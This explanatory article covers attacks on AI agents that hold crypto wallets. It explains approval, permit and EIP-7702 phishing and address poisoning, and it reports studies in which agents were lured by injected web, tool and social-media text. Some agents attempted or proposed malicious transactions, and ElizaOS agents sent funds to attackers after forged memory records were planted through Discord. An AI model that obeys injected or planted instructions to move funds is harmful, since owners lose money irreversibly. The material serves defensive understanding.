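# Phishing and malicious contracts: attacks on AI agents that sign blockchain transactions

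## What does an AI agent commit to when it signs a blockchain transaction?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools. Some agents now have tools that propose or sign transactions on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Assets on the ledger move when someone presents a valid digital signature, and a wallet is the hardware or software that manages the keys for producing that signature. An agent with a wallet can therefore spend money by itself. It also reads web pages, messages and token descriptions written by strangers, and calls programs it has never called before. A thief can try to change what the agent reads, or publish a program that takes more than it appears to.

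Developers already give agents wallets for small purchases. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported figures from the analytics company Chainalysis on x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service with cryptocurrency. The cumulative number of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase incubated, rose from about 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. Typically a developer puts USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, into the agent's wallet, and the agent buys data or computing power without asking a person about each purchase.

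These payment counts are weak evidence of how many agents hold wallets. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million across 198.9 million x402 settlements on three blockchains, or roughly 26 cents each. It concluded that most of the volume did not come from agents. Nothing on the ledger shows whether a language model or an ordinary script controls the payer, and anyone can inflate the count for almost nothing.

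### Keys, transactions and finality

This section describes Ethereum, whose program format Base and many other blockchains share. An ordinary Ethereum account is controlled by a private key, a long secret number used to produce signatures. Anyone can check a signature against the account's public address, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the key. The network checks nothing else about the signer, so it treats a valid signature from a thief, or from an agent misled by a web page, the same as one from the owner. For this reason, Alqithami (2026) calls signing authority a bearer asset, meaning that whoever possesses it can use it, in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards.

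A transaction is a signed instruction from an account. According to the Ethereum project's guide *Transactions*, it contains the sender's and recipient's addresses, an amount of ether (the network's currency), a nonce (a counter that numbers the account's transactions), limits on the fee, and an optional data field. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that can hold assets. If the recipient address belongs to a smart contract, the transaction runs that program. The first four bytes of the data field select which of the contract's functions to run, and the rest supplies the arguments.

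Tokens such as USDC are themselves contracts. To send USDC, the sender calls the USDC contract's transfer function, so the transaction's recipient field holds the token contract's address, and the payee's address appears only in the data field. A safeguard that checks only the recipient field would approve a USDC payment to anyone. The data field is a hard-to-read string of raw bytes, and signing it without knowing what it will do is called blind signing. A newer standard, ERC-7730, lets developers publish descriptions that wallets can use to translate the bytes into a sentence describing, for example, a swap of 1,000 USDC for at least 0.25 of another token.

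A signed transaction is broadcast to the network and waits in a public pool until a validator, one of the computers that assemble blocks, includes it in a block. Some time later the block becomes final, and from then on only an attack on the whole network, costing many billions of dollars, could alter it. If a transaction hits an error while it runs, its effects are undone, though the sender still pays for the computing. This does not help the victim of a theft that runs without error. No bank can reverse the transfer, so the victim ordinarily recovers the money only if the recipient sends it back.

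### What a signature can authorise

A transfer is the simplest transaction to sign. It moves a stated amount to a stated address once, so a wrong transfer can lose no more than that amount.

An approval sets a permission that outlasts the transaction. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), the standard interface for Ethereum tokens, defines a function that lets a token's owner authorize another address, the spender, to withdraw the token repeatedly up to a stated total, the allowance. An exchange contract needs this permission because it must pull in a user's USDC before it can swap it. But the token contract checks only that the allowance covers the withdrawal, not whether the owner got anything in return.

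With some tokens, the owner can grant an allowance without sending a transaction. Under *ERC-2612*, an extension of the token standard, the owner signs a message, called a permit, that names the spender, the amount, a serial number and a deadline. Anyone who has the permit can submit it to the token contract from any address, at any time up to the deadline, and the contract then sets the allowance. Signing a permit costs no fee and changes no balance, and the ledger shows no trace of it until someone submits it, so a safeguard that inspects only outgoing transactions will miss it. The deadline limits only the time for submission, so an allowance that has already been set stays in force after the deadline passes. A signer can also choose a deadline so distant that the permit effectively never expires.

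Delegating an account to a contract's code grants the widest access. EIP-7702 introduced this to Ethereum through a new type of transaction. The owner signs an authorisation that names a contract, and the transaction writes that contract's address into the account's code field. The account then behaves like the contract. Delegated code can reach everything in the account, whereas an approval reaches only one token. The code can be useful, for example by running an approval and a swap in one step, but malicious code can empty the account. The delegation stays in place until the owner replaces or clears it, although Ethereum's documentation describes the new behaviour as temporary. A single authorisation can also be valid on every compatible blockchain if the signer sets the chain ID to zero.

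### A 50 USDC swap and what it leaves behind

Suppose a wallet holds 500 USDC and its owner asks the agent to swap 50 of them for another token. The agent must first approve the exchange contract. It approves an unlimited amount, in practice the largest number that fits in the field, 2²⁵⁶ − 1. The contract carries out the swap and takes 50 USDC. Later the wallet receives 10,000 USDC.

Under the ERC-20 rules, the most that the spender can take at any moment is the smaller of two numbers, the wallet's balance and the allowance that remains:

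maximum loss = min(balance, remaining allowance)

An unlimited approval exposes the agent's entire balance of the approved token, including any tokens it receives later. If the agent instead approves exactly the 50 tokens needed for a swap, the swap uses up the allowance, and the contract can't take more under that approval.

| Moment | USDC in the wallet | Spender can take, unlimited approval | Spender can take, approval for 50 |
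|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in force, swap not yet run | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| After the swap | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| After the deposit of 10,000 | 10,450 | 10,450 | 0 |

So the agent put 10,450 USDC at risk to spend 50, and most of that money was not in the wallet when the agent signed. A later deposit is a realistic assumption for an agent's wallet. In the Chainalysis figures that Grigera Naón reported, around 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days.

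A token approval can lead to theft even if the exchange contract does nothing malicious on the day of the swap. MetaMask's *How to revoke smart contract allowances/token approvals*, a help page from the maker of a widely used wallet, says this can happen if hackers find a flaw in a contract that already holds approvals, or if the people behind the contract turn out to be thieves. Another Ethereum guide, *How to revoke token access*, warns that users who withdraw their funds from a platform into their own wallet are still exposed, because the platform's permission also covers the token in the wallet. Applications still ask for unlimited approvals because users would otherwise pay a fee to approve each swap.

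If the swap never runs, even an exact approval of 50 stays open until somebody uses or cancels it. A second approval for the same spender overwrites the first, so the owner can cancel by approving zero, which takes another transaction. Changing one non-zero amount to another is risky because a spender who sees a change from 50 to 80 waiting in the public pool can take the 50 before the change is processed and the 80 after, 130 in all. Vogelsteller and Buterin therefore advise wallet software to set the allowance to zero before setting a new amount.

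### Ordinary accounts and smart-contract wallets

An ordinary account needs only a valid signature to authorize a transaction. A smart-contract wallet holds the assets in a contract, whose code determines which requests it carries out. The code can require signatures from two out of three people, cap daily spending, or block calls to any address outside an allowlist, a list of the only addresses, contracts or functions the wallet may use.

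Contracts on Ethereum cannot start transactions themselves, which used to make wallets built as contracts awkward to use. The ERC-4337 standard provides a way around this. The agent writes a request (a "user operation") and signs it with its own key, often a session key, which has limited powers and expires. A separate node packs the request into a normal transaction and sends it to a shared contract named EntryPoint. EntryPoint first calls the wallet's validation code, and a request that breaks the wallet's rules goes no further, regardless of what text persuaded the agent to make it. Alqithami warns that badly written validation code can recreate the broad, weakly limited authority of an ordinary account.

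The wallet's code can't enforce its rules on every transfer. An allowance is stored in the token contract, and a spender uses it by calling that contract directly, so the wallet's validation code never runs. A cap of 100 USDC a day therefore doesn't limit spending under an unlimited approval that the wallet has already granted. The wallet has to block such an approval when the agent requests it. Under EIP-7702, an ordinary account can delegate to wallet code and gain its features, but the account keeps its original private key, which can still bypass every rule. Even if the wallet code normally requires several signatures, that key alone can authorize a transaction.

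### From request to broadcast

Alqithami divides an agent's action on a blockchain into six stages: observe, reason, plan, authorise, execute and verify. In the 50 USDC swap, they run roughly as follows. The agent reads the owner's request, looks up prices and the token's address, perhaps opens a web page about the exchange, and checks its memory for notes from earlier sessions. It then picks a tool, such as a swap function on a tool server, and uses it to build a transaction that names a contract, a function and an amount. The signer, which holds the private key and may be the agent or a separate component, signs the transaction. The transaction then goes to the network, and a careful agent checks the result.

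In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in a model's input so that the model acts on them as if they came from its user or operator. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content the agent fetches, such as a web page, a token's description or a tool's reply.

| Step | Where an attacker can write or interfere | What a defender can check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The request itself, if strangers can message the agent | Who is asking, and what that person may ask for |
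| Gather outside data and memory | Web pages, token names, governance posts, transaction metadata, price feeds, stored notes | Agreement between independent sources; separation of fetched text from instructions |
| Choose a tool | Tool descriptions and tool replies | A fixed list of known tools |
| Build the transaction | Look-alike contracts and tokens; software between the preview and the signer | The decoded recipient, function and amount; a simulation, meaning a trial run on a copy of the chain's current state |
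| Sign | The key itself, or a session key with excessive powers | Spending limits, allowlists, a person's consent |
| Broadcast | The public pool, where others can read the transaction and trade ahead of it | A minimum acceptable price; afterwards, the new balances and allowances |

Most of the opportunities for a stranger to insert content come early in the process. By the time the signer sees a transaction, an address from the owner looks the same as one from a planted web page, so a check at that point has to compare the transaction with the request or with fixed rules. After broadcast, an agent that notices an unexpected approval can still revoke it before the spender uses it, but it can't undo a completed transfer.

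A developer also cannot simply keep outside text away from payments. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in "agentic commerce", describes how the x402 payment protocol works. An agent requests a web resource, the server replies with the status code for "payment required" and a set of payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The instructions come from the seller, and the agent often has no earlier dealings with that seller to compare them with.

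### From read-only agents to autonomous signers

Agents differ in how much of this sequence they carry out alone. Alqithami sorts them into five patterns by the authority they hold:

- A read-only agent analyses the chain and cannot submit anything. It can still cost its user money, by passing on false data that the user acts on.
- An intent-generating agent drafts a transaction, shows a preview and leaves the signature to a person. The weak point is the person's ability to understand the preview.
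- An agent with delegated execution signs within limits that a smart-contract wallet enforces, for example calls to one exchange and no more than 100 USDC a day. The danger moves to gaps in the limits.
- An autonomous signer constructs, signs and submits transactions with no person consenting to each one.
- In a multi-agent workflow, one agent proposes, others verify, and a further one executes only what a quorum has passed.

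Alqithami considers the last arrangement the safest form of autonomous action on a blockchain, based on its architecture rather than on tests of how such groups behave under attack. The argument holds only if the verifiers fail independently of the proposer, and Alqithami also warns that agents built on similar language models may fail together. A planted instruction that fools one copy of a model has a fair chance of fooling another.

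Mao and colleagues use a four-level scale that measures human oversight more than signing power. At level 0, the agent only advises. At level 1, it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2, it executes a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review periodically. At level 3, people set only goals and overall constraints. Mao and colleagues use "delegated" to mean wide discretion, whereas Alqithami uses it to mean narrow, enforced permissions. A wallet with a tight daily cap that nobody checks for a month would be modest on Alqithami's scale but could rank fairly high on Mao and colleagues' scale.

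Mao and colleagues define an autonomous financial agent as one that keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no approval for each transaction, and interacts with outside systems. An x402 buyer with a funded wallet fits this definition even if it never spends more than a few cents at a time. Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the language model either controls the private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. Alqithami advises against direct control, recommending that an autonomous signer send its requests to separate signing infrastructure and never keep a long-lived private key in its own memory or files.

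## Do the phishing tricks used on people also work on agents?

A thief can empty a wallet without its private key by getting the owner to sign a malicious transaction or message. *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the harmful content is in a transaction's data field or a signed message, where few people can read it. The paper sorts the tricks by mechanism, and most of the categories apply to any signer, whether a person or an AI agent.

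### What the victim signs

The trick that accounts for the most stolen value asks the victim to approve the thief as a spender of their tokens. The thief advertises a fake website through forged or hijacked social-media accounts, and the site asks visitors to connect a wallet and sign a transaction. The transaction calls the genuine approval function in the genuine contract of a token such as USDC, but it names an address the thief controls as the spender. The token standard allows any address to be the spender, including a personal account, so the contract does not reject the transaction. Approvals can be broader for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which each represent one particular item such as a picture. A single call to the function setApprovalForAll gives another address control of every item the owner holds in a collection.

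A drainer is a contract or service that turns such signatures into thefts. Check Point Research's *Inferno Drainer Reloaded* describes a service whose contracts take funds from victims lured by its customers. The operators use each contract only once and change addresses often, which gets them past the anti-phishing protections in wallet applications. Check Point Research estimated that the service took more than $9 million from over 30,000 people in six months, or about $300 each.

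A permit gives the thief the same allowance through a signed message, which the token contract accepts because its signature, serial number and deadline are valid. Sellers on NFT marketplaces also sign sale orders off-chain. In *With Trail to Follow*, Yang, Liu and Wu (2023) reconstructed a case in which a forged email told OpenSea users to migrate their listings for an upgrade. The wallet displayed only a hexadecimal string, which encoded an order to sell for zero. The marketplace contract confirmed that the seller had signed and that the order had not expired, and one victim lost 33 tokens. Chen and colleagues found a subtler version on another marketplace, Blur, where the order showed a realistic price of 5 ether but set a 100% fee, payable to the thief.

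Address poisoning leads the victim to make an ordinary payment to the wrong address. Wallets usually display only the first and last few characters of an address, so the attacker generates one that matches a regular payee's at both ends and plants it in the victim's transaction history. The attacker can do this by sending the victim a tiny sum or a counterfeit token with a familiar name. The attacker can also plant a payment that seems to come from the victim. Some token contracts will record a stranger's transfer of zero tokens from the victim to the look-alike address, because a stranger's allowance is zero by default and a withdrawal of zero does not exceed it. Chen and colleagues describe how the exchange Binance sent 10 million USDT, another dollar token, to a correct address and then, in an equally valid transaction, sent 20 million to a look-alike that a scammer had planted in its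 history.

Fake claims rely on misleading function names. A contract's developer can give a function any name, and the network doesn't check that the name matches what the code does. A scam contract offers a function called Claim, which supposedly releases free tokens (an airdrop), or one called SecurityUpdate, which is supposedly for wallet maintenance. Calling the function with ether attached sends the ether to the contract, and only the scammer can withdraw it.

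An EIP-7702 delegation hands over the whole account with one signature. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack*, point out that the authorisation names a contract but contains nothing about its code, and that wallets typically show the outer transaction but not the list of authorisations inside it. The network also records the delegation before it runs the rest of the transaction and keeps it even if the rest fails, so an owner or agent who sees "failed" may wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

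Qi and colleagues tried this on a local test chain, using a patch that imitates EIP-7702 because their software did not support it. The victim's account held 10,000 test ether and 2,000 test tokens. One signature installed the malicious code. When the victim then sent 0.1 ether to its own address, the code sent the attacker all the tokens and all but about 0.007 ether. The attacker collected the remainder by calling the account directly. An unrelated contract later sent 0.1 ether to the empty account, and the code forwarded that to the attacker too.

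The same team showed that one authorisation with its chain ID set to zero could take over the account on three separate test chains. This worked because the account had not been used on any of them, so the authorisation's nonce matched on all three. On a chain where the account's nonce differs, the authorisation is invalid unless the account's nonce later reaches the signed value.

A theft from Binance in October 2026 showed how much an attacker can take through a delegation on the live network. According to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, one transaction carried 50 signed authorisations for a Binance wallet. Less than four minutes later, a single call moved 167,464 ether, about 1.6 billion USDT and dozens of other tokens out of it. Tomlin (2026), in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, noted that the thieves emptied other addresses with regular transfers. The attacker could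 already sign with the wallet's key, so the case is not evidence about phishing.

### What people have lost

Chen and colleagues found 130,637 phishing transactions on Ethereum between 31 December 2022 and 27 October 2023, through which scammers took $341.9 million. The team started with 101 public complaints and reports, and two security experts checked the transactions by hand. The team then sampled more transactions from the scammers' addresses, which brought the total to 5,000. They compared these with 13,557 transactions from well-known investors and developers, used the differences to write detection rules, and ran the rules on all Ethereum transactions from the period.

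| Type of trick | Thefts | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals and permits | 47,762 | $201.9 million | $4,227 |
| NFT sale orders | 14,999 | $57.5 million | $3,833 |
| Address poisoning | 1,050 | $64.0 million | $60,993 |
| Fake claims and wallet updates | 66,826 | $18.5 million | $277 |

The rules rarely raised false alarms. In a one-month trial, the team reviewed all 12,050 detections and rejected 84. The team has less evidence on thefts the rules missed, because it looked for them only among addresses that the blockchain explorer Etherscan had already labelled as phishing. The dollar figures are approximate because the team priced only a handful of leading tokens and valued each stolen NFT at the lowest asking price in its collection.

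Of the 13,877 permits that succeeded on the token contracts in the study, 46% were phishing, compared with 5% of the 4.2 million approvals. The percentage was high because few people were using permits at the time, and phishing approvals outnumbered phishing permits by more than thirty to one. Still, a signer had good reason to be suspicious of a permit request in 2023.

Yang and colleagues studied an earlier wave of thefts by 469 accounts that phished for NFTs up to October 2022. The accounts stole 19,514 NFTs and earned 8,858 ether, about $18.6 million. That sum understates the victims' losses, since the thieves had sold only about a third of what they took. False sale orders and fraudulent approvals each had roughly 1,800 victims. The largest group, 2,544 people, had their private key stolen, or their recovery phrase, a list of ordinary words that encodes the key. Some had typed it into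 a fake website, and others had installed a malicious software package that sent it to the thief. Another 719 transferred an NFT to the scammer themselves, typically after seeing a forged screenshot of a payment.

More recent figures appear to show a steep decline in losses. Scam Sniffer, which tracks websites that trick visitors into signing harmful transactions, counted $83.85 million in losses and 106,106 victims in all of 2025, down from $494 million and 332,000 victims in 2024. Its figure for 2023, $295 million across Ethereum and compatible chains, is of the same order as Chen and colleagues' total for approvals, permits and sale orders. Permits were used in the largest theft of 2025, $6.5 million, and accounted for 38% of the money lost in thefts of at least $1 million. Two thefts in August used EIP-7702 to bundle several harmful operations into one signature and took $2.54 million.

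Scam Sniffer counts only thefts through phishing websites, so the decline in its figures does not cover every trick. CyLab (2026), Carnegie Mellon University's security institute, reported that researchers at the university detected a $50 million loss to a poisoned address on 19 December 2025. Scam Sniffer's total for that whole month is $2.04 million, so it excludes this loss. Scam Sniffer suggests that some of the decline may reflect a shift to methods that are harder to track, and it found that losses rise and fall with market activity.

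The Carnegie Mellon team also measured address poisoning over a longer period, from July 2022 to June 2024. They found about 270 million attempts against 17 million victims on Ethereum and the compatible Binance Smart Chain, with losses of at least $83.8 million. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, but each cost so little that some groups earned 10 to 20 times what they spent.

Qi and colleagues studied EIP-7702 using on-chain transactions and public analytics, covering more than 150,000 events and 26,000 addresses. Nearly half of the authorisations went to contract families with links to crime. Some of these may not have come from phishing, because a thief with a stolen key produces the same kind of authorisation. The total stolen is also uncertain, because the reported losses are hard to reconcile. One victim lost more than 3,300 ether, but the losses through each of the two worst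 contracts were put at just over 400 ether, so that victim's money would have had to leave through many contracts.

### What changes when a model signs

The ledger does not show whether a person or an agent controlled a victim's account, but much of this data predates agents with wallets, and the lures were designed for people. Claims about how well these lures work on language models rest mostly on argument.

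Visual imitation probably matters less for agents. A tool normally gives an agent all 40 characters of an address, not the shortened form that makes address poisoning easier, and an agent that reads a page as text may never see a copied logo. But poisoning also works by putting the wrong address where the payer looks for the right one. CyLab describes people who copy a payee's address from their transaction history, and an agent told to "pay the supplier again" could do the same if history is its only record. Checking the full address helps only if the agent has a trusted one to compare it with, which is why the Carnegie Mellon researchers advise keeping a list of approved payees.

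Words may matter more to an agent than to a person, since nearly everything the agent knows about a transaction arrives as text. A function named ClaimRewards, a token description or a page of documentation can look like ordinary information relevant to the task. Yang and colleagues found that fake NFT sites changed the ending of a genuine domain name or added a word to it. A model can spot such a change more easily than a hurried person can, if it knows the genuine name and has a reason to check.

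The usual advice to people is to slow down and look again before sending. An autonomous signer won't pause unless its developer builds that in. But software can repeat the same check on every payment without getting tired, and it can look up facts that people take on trust. The forged payment screenshots in Yang and colleagues' cases would not fool an agent that queried the ledger for the incoming payment.

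Agents more clearly lose the warnings that wallet applications show people in a pop-up window, because an agent that signs through a programming interface may never open that window. It is harder to judge how much protection this removes, since drainers already evade many of the warnings and wallets often fail to display delegations at all. A developer could return the same warning to the agent as text, but the model might ignore it.

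Agents could be more profitable targets than people. People respond differently to the same trick, so an address poisoner sends millions of attempts and hopes for a few careless victims. Agents that use the same model and similar instructions are likely to respond alike, and a thief can test a lure privately on a copy of the model until it works. CyLab reports that poisoners already prefer accounts that hold large balances or transact often, and a purchasing agent could easily do the latter.

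Agents might respond to a mistake better than people do. Chen and colleagues examined 5,000 victims of approval phishing and found that only 26% revoked the approval. Another 33% moved their assets elsewhere and abandoned the account, and 40% did nothing, which left any later deposit exposed. An agent can check for unfamiliar approvals after every transaction, although an automated drainer can use one almost as soon as it takes effect.

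### Twenty episodes with two Claude models

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) tested some of these lures on AI agents. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model, each operated a wallet through a command-line tool and proposed transactions. Each model attempted the same ten tasks once, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the tasks contained an attack, planted in material the agent would read while working.

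| Lure | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed invoice with a poisoned address | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Promotion for a fake exchange pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Airdrop claim that drains the wallet | Declined | Reported attempting it |
| Governance post asking for ownership of the wallet's vault | Declined | Reported attempting it |
| Fake bridge in the documentation | Proposed the deposit | Proposed the deposit |
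| "Fee" to a stranger in a price tool's reply | Swapped without paying it | Abandoned the whole task |

Each cell in the table records a single try. A lure that succeeds four times in five still fails once in five, so one refusal is weak evidence of how a model would respond to the same lure again. A safety filter in the software that ran the agent blocked both of Haiku's reported attempts before they became proposals, and an agent without such a filter might have gone further. The evidence for these attempts is the model's own account, because Ghosh released condensed versions of the agents' reports, not full transcripts.

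Ghosh also told the agents that they were on a local research chain, and suggests that this may have made them more careful than they would be in real use. It could equally have made them less careful, since no real money was at stake. The six lures were fairly conventional. None asked for a permit, the type of signature behind the largest phishing thefts of 2025, or for an EIP-7702 delegation, the type that exposes the most.

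The fake bridge is the most informative case because it worked on both models. A bridge takes assets on one blockchain and releases equivalent assets on another. Even a genuine bridge returns nothing to the wallet immediately, so the transaction shows no obvious sign of fraud. In the airdrop and ownership lures, the attacker wanted something the owner had not requested, but here the owner's task required a deposit, which was also what the attacker wanted. No money moved because a transaction guard that Ghosh was testing blocked both deposits.

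Ghosh concludes that capable agents resist most injections and that the remaining danger comes from fake infrastructure, which looks legitimate when judged by intent alone. The fake exchange pool does not quite fit this explanation, since both models ignored it, probably because they had better options. Ghosh's test world contained five honest pools but, as he describes it, no honest bridge. The agents may have avoided the fake pool because they had a familiar alternative, without recognising it as fake.

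Another test in the same paper suggests that seeing the full address does not reliably protect a model. Ghosh gave Claude Opus 5.5 transactions proposed by a script, along with the owner's task and the decoded calls, and asked it to allow or deny each one. The model could see the full addresses, and known ones were labeled, as they would be in a wallet. It allowed two of five payments to a poisoned address and all five deposits into the fake bridge. Five variants of each attack are too few for a reliable rate, and the model was reviewing about 48 transactions at a time, which may have made it less attentive.

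## How can text an agent reads make it move money?

Most of the lures in Ghosh's tests offered the agent something, such as free tokens or a cheaper trade. An agent may also move money because it mistakes text it reads for an instruction from its owner. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which words came from its owner. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) exploited this weakness in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade, post on social media and operate wallets. Bots built with ElizaOS managed more than $25 million in assets at the time.

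### Where an attacker can put an instruction

Patlan and colleagues use the word "context" for everything the model has in front of it when it picks an action. At step t the context has four parts:

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

The agent's context has four parts: the user's prompt (p), outside data such as web pages, prices and replies from tools (d), fixed knowledge supplied by the developer (k), and the stored history of earlier interactions (h). Given this context, the model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions, and the agent carries out the most probable one. The attacker cannot alter the model but can add text to part of the context. The attack succeeds if the added text makes the agent likely to do something it otherwise would not, such as paying a stranger.

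| Kind of injection | Part of the context it changes | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Prompt (p) | A way to message the agent as a user | A chat message telling the agent to drop its rules and pay an address |
| Indirect | Outside data (d) | A place to publish text that the agent will fetch | A web page with a payment request hidden in it |
| Memory | History (h) | A conversation that the agent saves, or write access to its database | A false record of an agreed change of payment address |

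Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends on whom the developer counts as a user. An agent that answers the public on X receives messages from strangers, which Patlan and colleagues classify as outside data because the agent works for its operator. But each message is also a request addressed to the agent, and in the model's input, it can closely resemble a prompt.

Memory injection lasts because the agent adds each exchange to its stored history. Each new request brings a new prompt and usually new outside data, so a poisoned web page works only if the agent acts on it at once or fetches it again. A false record saved at step 1, however, can still reach the model at step 100 if the software keeps retrieving it, and filtering later inputs does not remove it. The agent can save the record without doing anything unusual, so a monitor has little to detect. The person who eventually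 loses money may never have seen the attacker's message.

Attacks on stored memory predate this study. According to Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, a researcher found he could plant false memories in ChatGPT's long-term memory. A month later he showed that if the model was made to open a link to a malicious image, the macOS app would send him a copy of everything the user and ChatGPT wrote from then on.

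### From a reply on X to a false record

Patlan and colleagues connected an ElizaOS agent to an account on X and to an Ethereum wallet, and told it to post and to answer replies. One reply was a request to transfer 0.001 ether to "my other account", with an address. The agent made the transfer on Sepolia, a public test network. Ether on Sepolia has no value, so the team repeated the request for the main Ethereum network, and the agent sent real ether.

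The reply asked the agent to use its transfer function, with no disguise or technical trick. Nothing in the software checked whether the person asking had any right to the money.

The team then changed the X plugin, which connects the agent to X, to wrap fetched text in tags marking it as data. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, included an instruction to treat anything inside the tags as untrusted and not act on it. This stopped the attack, but the test was weak because the attack was a plain request whose writer hadn't tried to get around the tags.

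The defence failed when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, such as a direct call to the agent's programming interface. In that situation, no prompt-based defence on X blocked a stranger's malicious transfer request. This happened because ElizaOS keeps the history of all users, sessions and platforms in one external database and supplies parts of it to the model with later requests. Patlan and colleagues concluded that the model did not flag the stranger's request because it resembled a transfer that had already gone through.

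An attacker can invent a past transfer instead of relying on the owner to make a convenient one. The team did this with a single long message on Discord, a chat service. The message opened with ordinary thanks and closed with a question about flowers. The middle imitated the format of ElizaOS's stored log, including its user labels. It contained a fake notice from an administrator that all transfers must go to a certain address, a fake reply in which the agent agreed, and a fake example of a past transfer handled that way. The agent answered only the question about flowers, but saved the whole message.

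When a user on X then asked the agent to send 0.001 test ether to one address, the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead. The user's request was legitimate, and nothing on X contained an instruction from the attacker. The agent's public reply gave the wrong address in full, so an attentive user could have noticed, but the transfer went through within the same minute. A planted record could also make the agent hide what it had changed. For example, Patlan and colleagues describe a record that makes the agent copy trades with 50 times leverage, meaning mostly borrowed money, while its reply to the user looks normal.

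The team also edited the agent's memory directly. Using an ElizaOS plugin for Cosmos, a family of blockchains separate from Ethereum, they inserted a line into the agent's database instructing it to override the recipient of all future transfers. When a user then requested a transfer to a named recipient on a Cosmos test network, the agent sent the funds to the attacker instead. This attack requires write access to the database, which is harder to get than a Discord account. Patlan and colleagues consider it feasible because many ElizaOS bots keep their data in online storage. They also cite an earlier case in which attackers promoted fraudulent tokens by altering the files that define agents' characters.

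These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often. CrAIBench, a benchmark by the same team, measures success rates, and planted memories succeeded more often than injected prompts on all four models tested. The demonstrations also show less about persistence than the paper's argument might suggest. In the published screenshots, the record clearly carried over from Discord to X, but the Discord message is from 8:59 p.m. and the request on X is from 9:00 p.m. The claim that the record would still work weeks later is an inference from the database's design, and it depends on which old records the software retrieves.

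### Why hiding the key did not help

ElizaOS already followed the common security advice to keep the private key away from the model. Its plugins hold the credentials in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the software, and the model never receives them. If the model had the key, it could include it in a reply, and the thief would then control the account permanently.

But the attacker on X did not need the key. When a request arrives, the model decides whether to call the plugin's transfer function and fills in the network, amount and recipient, and the plugin signs a transaction with those values. In the Discord attack, the planted record included an example of the exact output the transfer function expects, with the attacker's address as the recipient. The plugin received a correctly formatted instruction from the model and had no separate record of the user's request to check it against.

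Mao and colleagues looked for failures of this kind when they compiled their list of 12 attack paths. For each pair of layers in an agent system, such as reasoning and key custody, they asked whether a compromise in one could cause harm in the other while bypassing the second layer's defences. A sandbox guards against someone extracting the key, but here nobody tried to extract it. Consensys, the company behind MetaMask, similarly told the US standards agency NIST in March 2026 that agents are software with delegated authority and that the main risk is abuse of that authority (Consensys' *AI agents are handling real money* summarises the letter).

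Hiding the key still limits the damage, because the attacker can use only the functions that the plugin offers and must mislead the model into calling them. The protection depends on what those functions can do, and one that can set unlimited approvals still leaves a great deal exposed.

ElizaOS's creator, Shaw Walters, responded that suitable access control mitigates the risk, according to HEAL Security's *New attack can steal cryptocurrency by planting false memories in AI chatbots*. Patlan replied that the attack can defeat any defence based on users' roles. In the case study, a rule that only the owner may request transfers would have stopped the reply on X but not the redirected payment, because an authorised person can make that request and the planted record changes only where the money goes. To prevent that with access control, the developer would have to restrict who can write to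 the shared memory, or check the recipient separately from the model.

Restricting the shared memory makes ElizaOS agents less useful to the people they serve. These are often online communities that vote on how to spend shared funds, and members want an agent that remembers what the group discussed and decided. Other agent platforms, including Zerebro and Game by Virtuals, use similar shared memories for the same reason.

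### ElizaOS since the study

The tests date from March 2025, and ElizaOS has changed since then. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Patlan and colleagues write that the framework blocks many straightforward injections by default. It also logs the attempts, which can make the agent more resistant to an identical message. They still describe memory injection as effective, because neither ElizaOS nor the model verifies who wrote a stored record. They leave out the Cosmos test because, they say, it assumes a more powerful attacker than the one they consider.

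ElizaOS's online documentation, which now covers version 1.x, lists functions for retrieving or deleting the memories of a single "room" (roughly one conversation space) and for creating sessions that expire. Separating memories by room could keep a record planted on Discord from affecting a payment on X, provided the agent retrieves only the current room's records when it handles money. The documentation also covers running agents in hardware enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. Enclaves help keep keys and data from whoever operates the machine, but they don't correct false records in the agent's memory.

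Some of the basic access control that Walters had in mind was still not in place at the end of 2025. A December strategy brief from ElizaOS (2025) lists mandatory authentication by default, with an explicit opt-out for development, as a high priority and suggests giving 30% of resources to security. Authentication establishes who is connecting to the agent, but not whether a message from a properly identified user contains a forged log.

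Two automated audits from May 2026 suggest that public posts can still influence an agent's payments in at least some configurations. Both examined a third-party "skill", a package of instructions that teaches an agent to work with ElizaOS. One, published on skills.sh, warned that posts from Discord, Telegram, X and Farcaster enter the agent's memory and can influence functions that send or swap tokens. The other, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *eliza* (2026), noted the same kind of exposure but rated the skill safe overall. The audits identify a possible attack path, which is much weaker evidence than repeating the 2025 tests on a current release would provide.

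### Text stored on the blockchain

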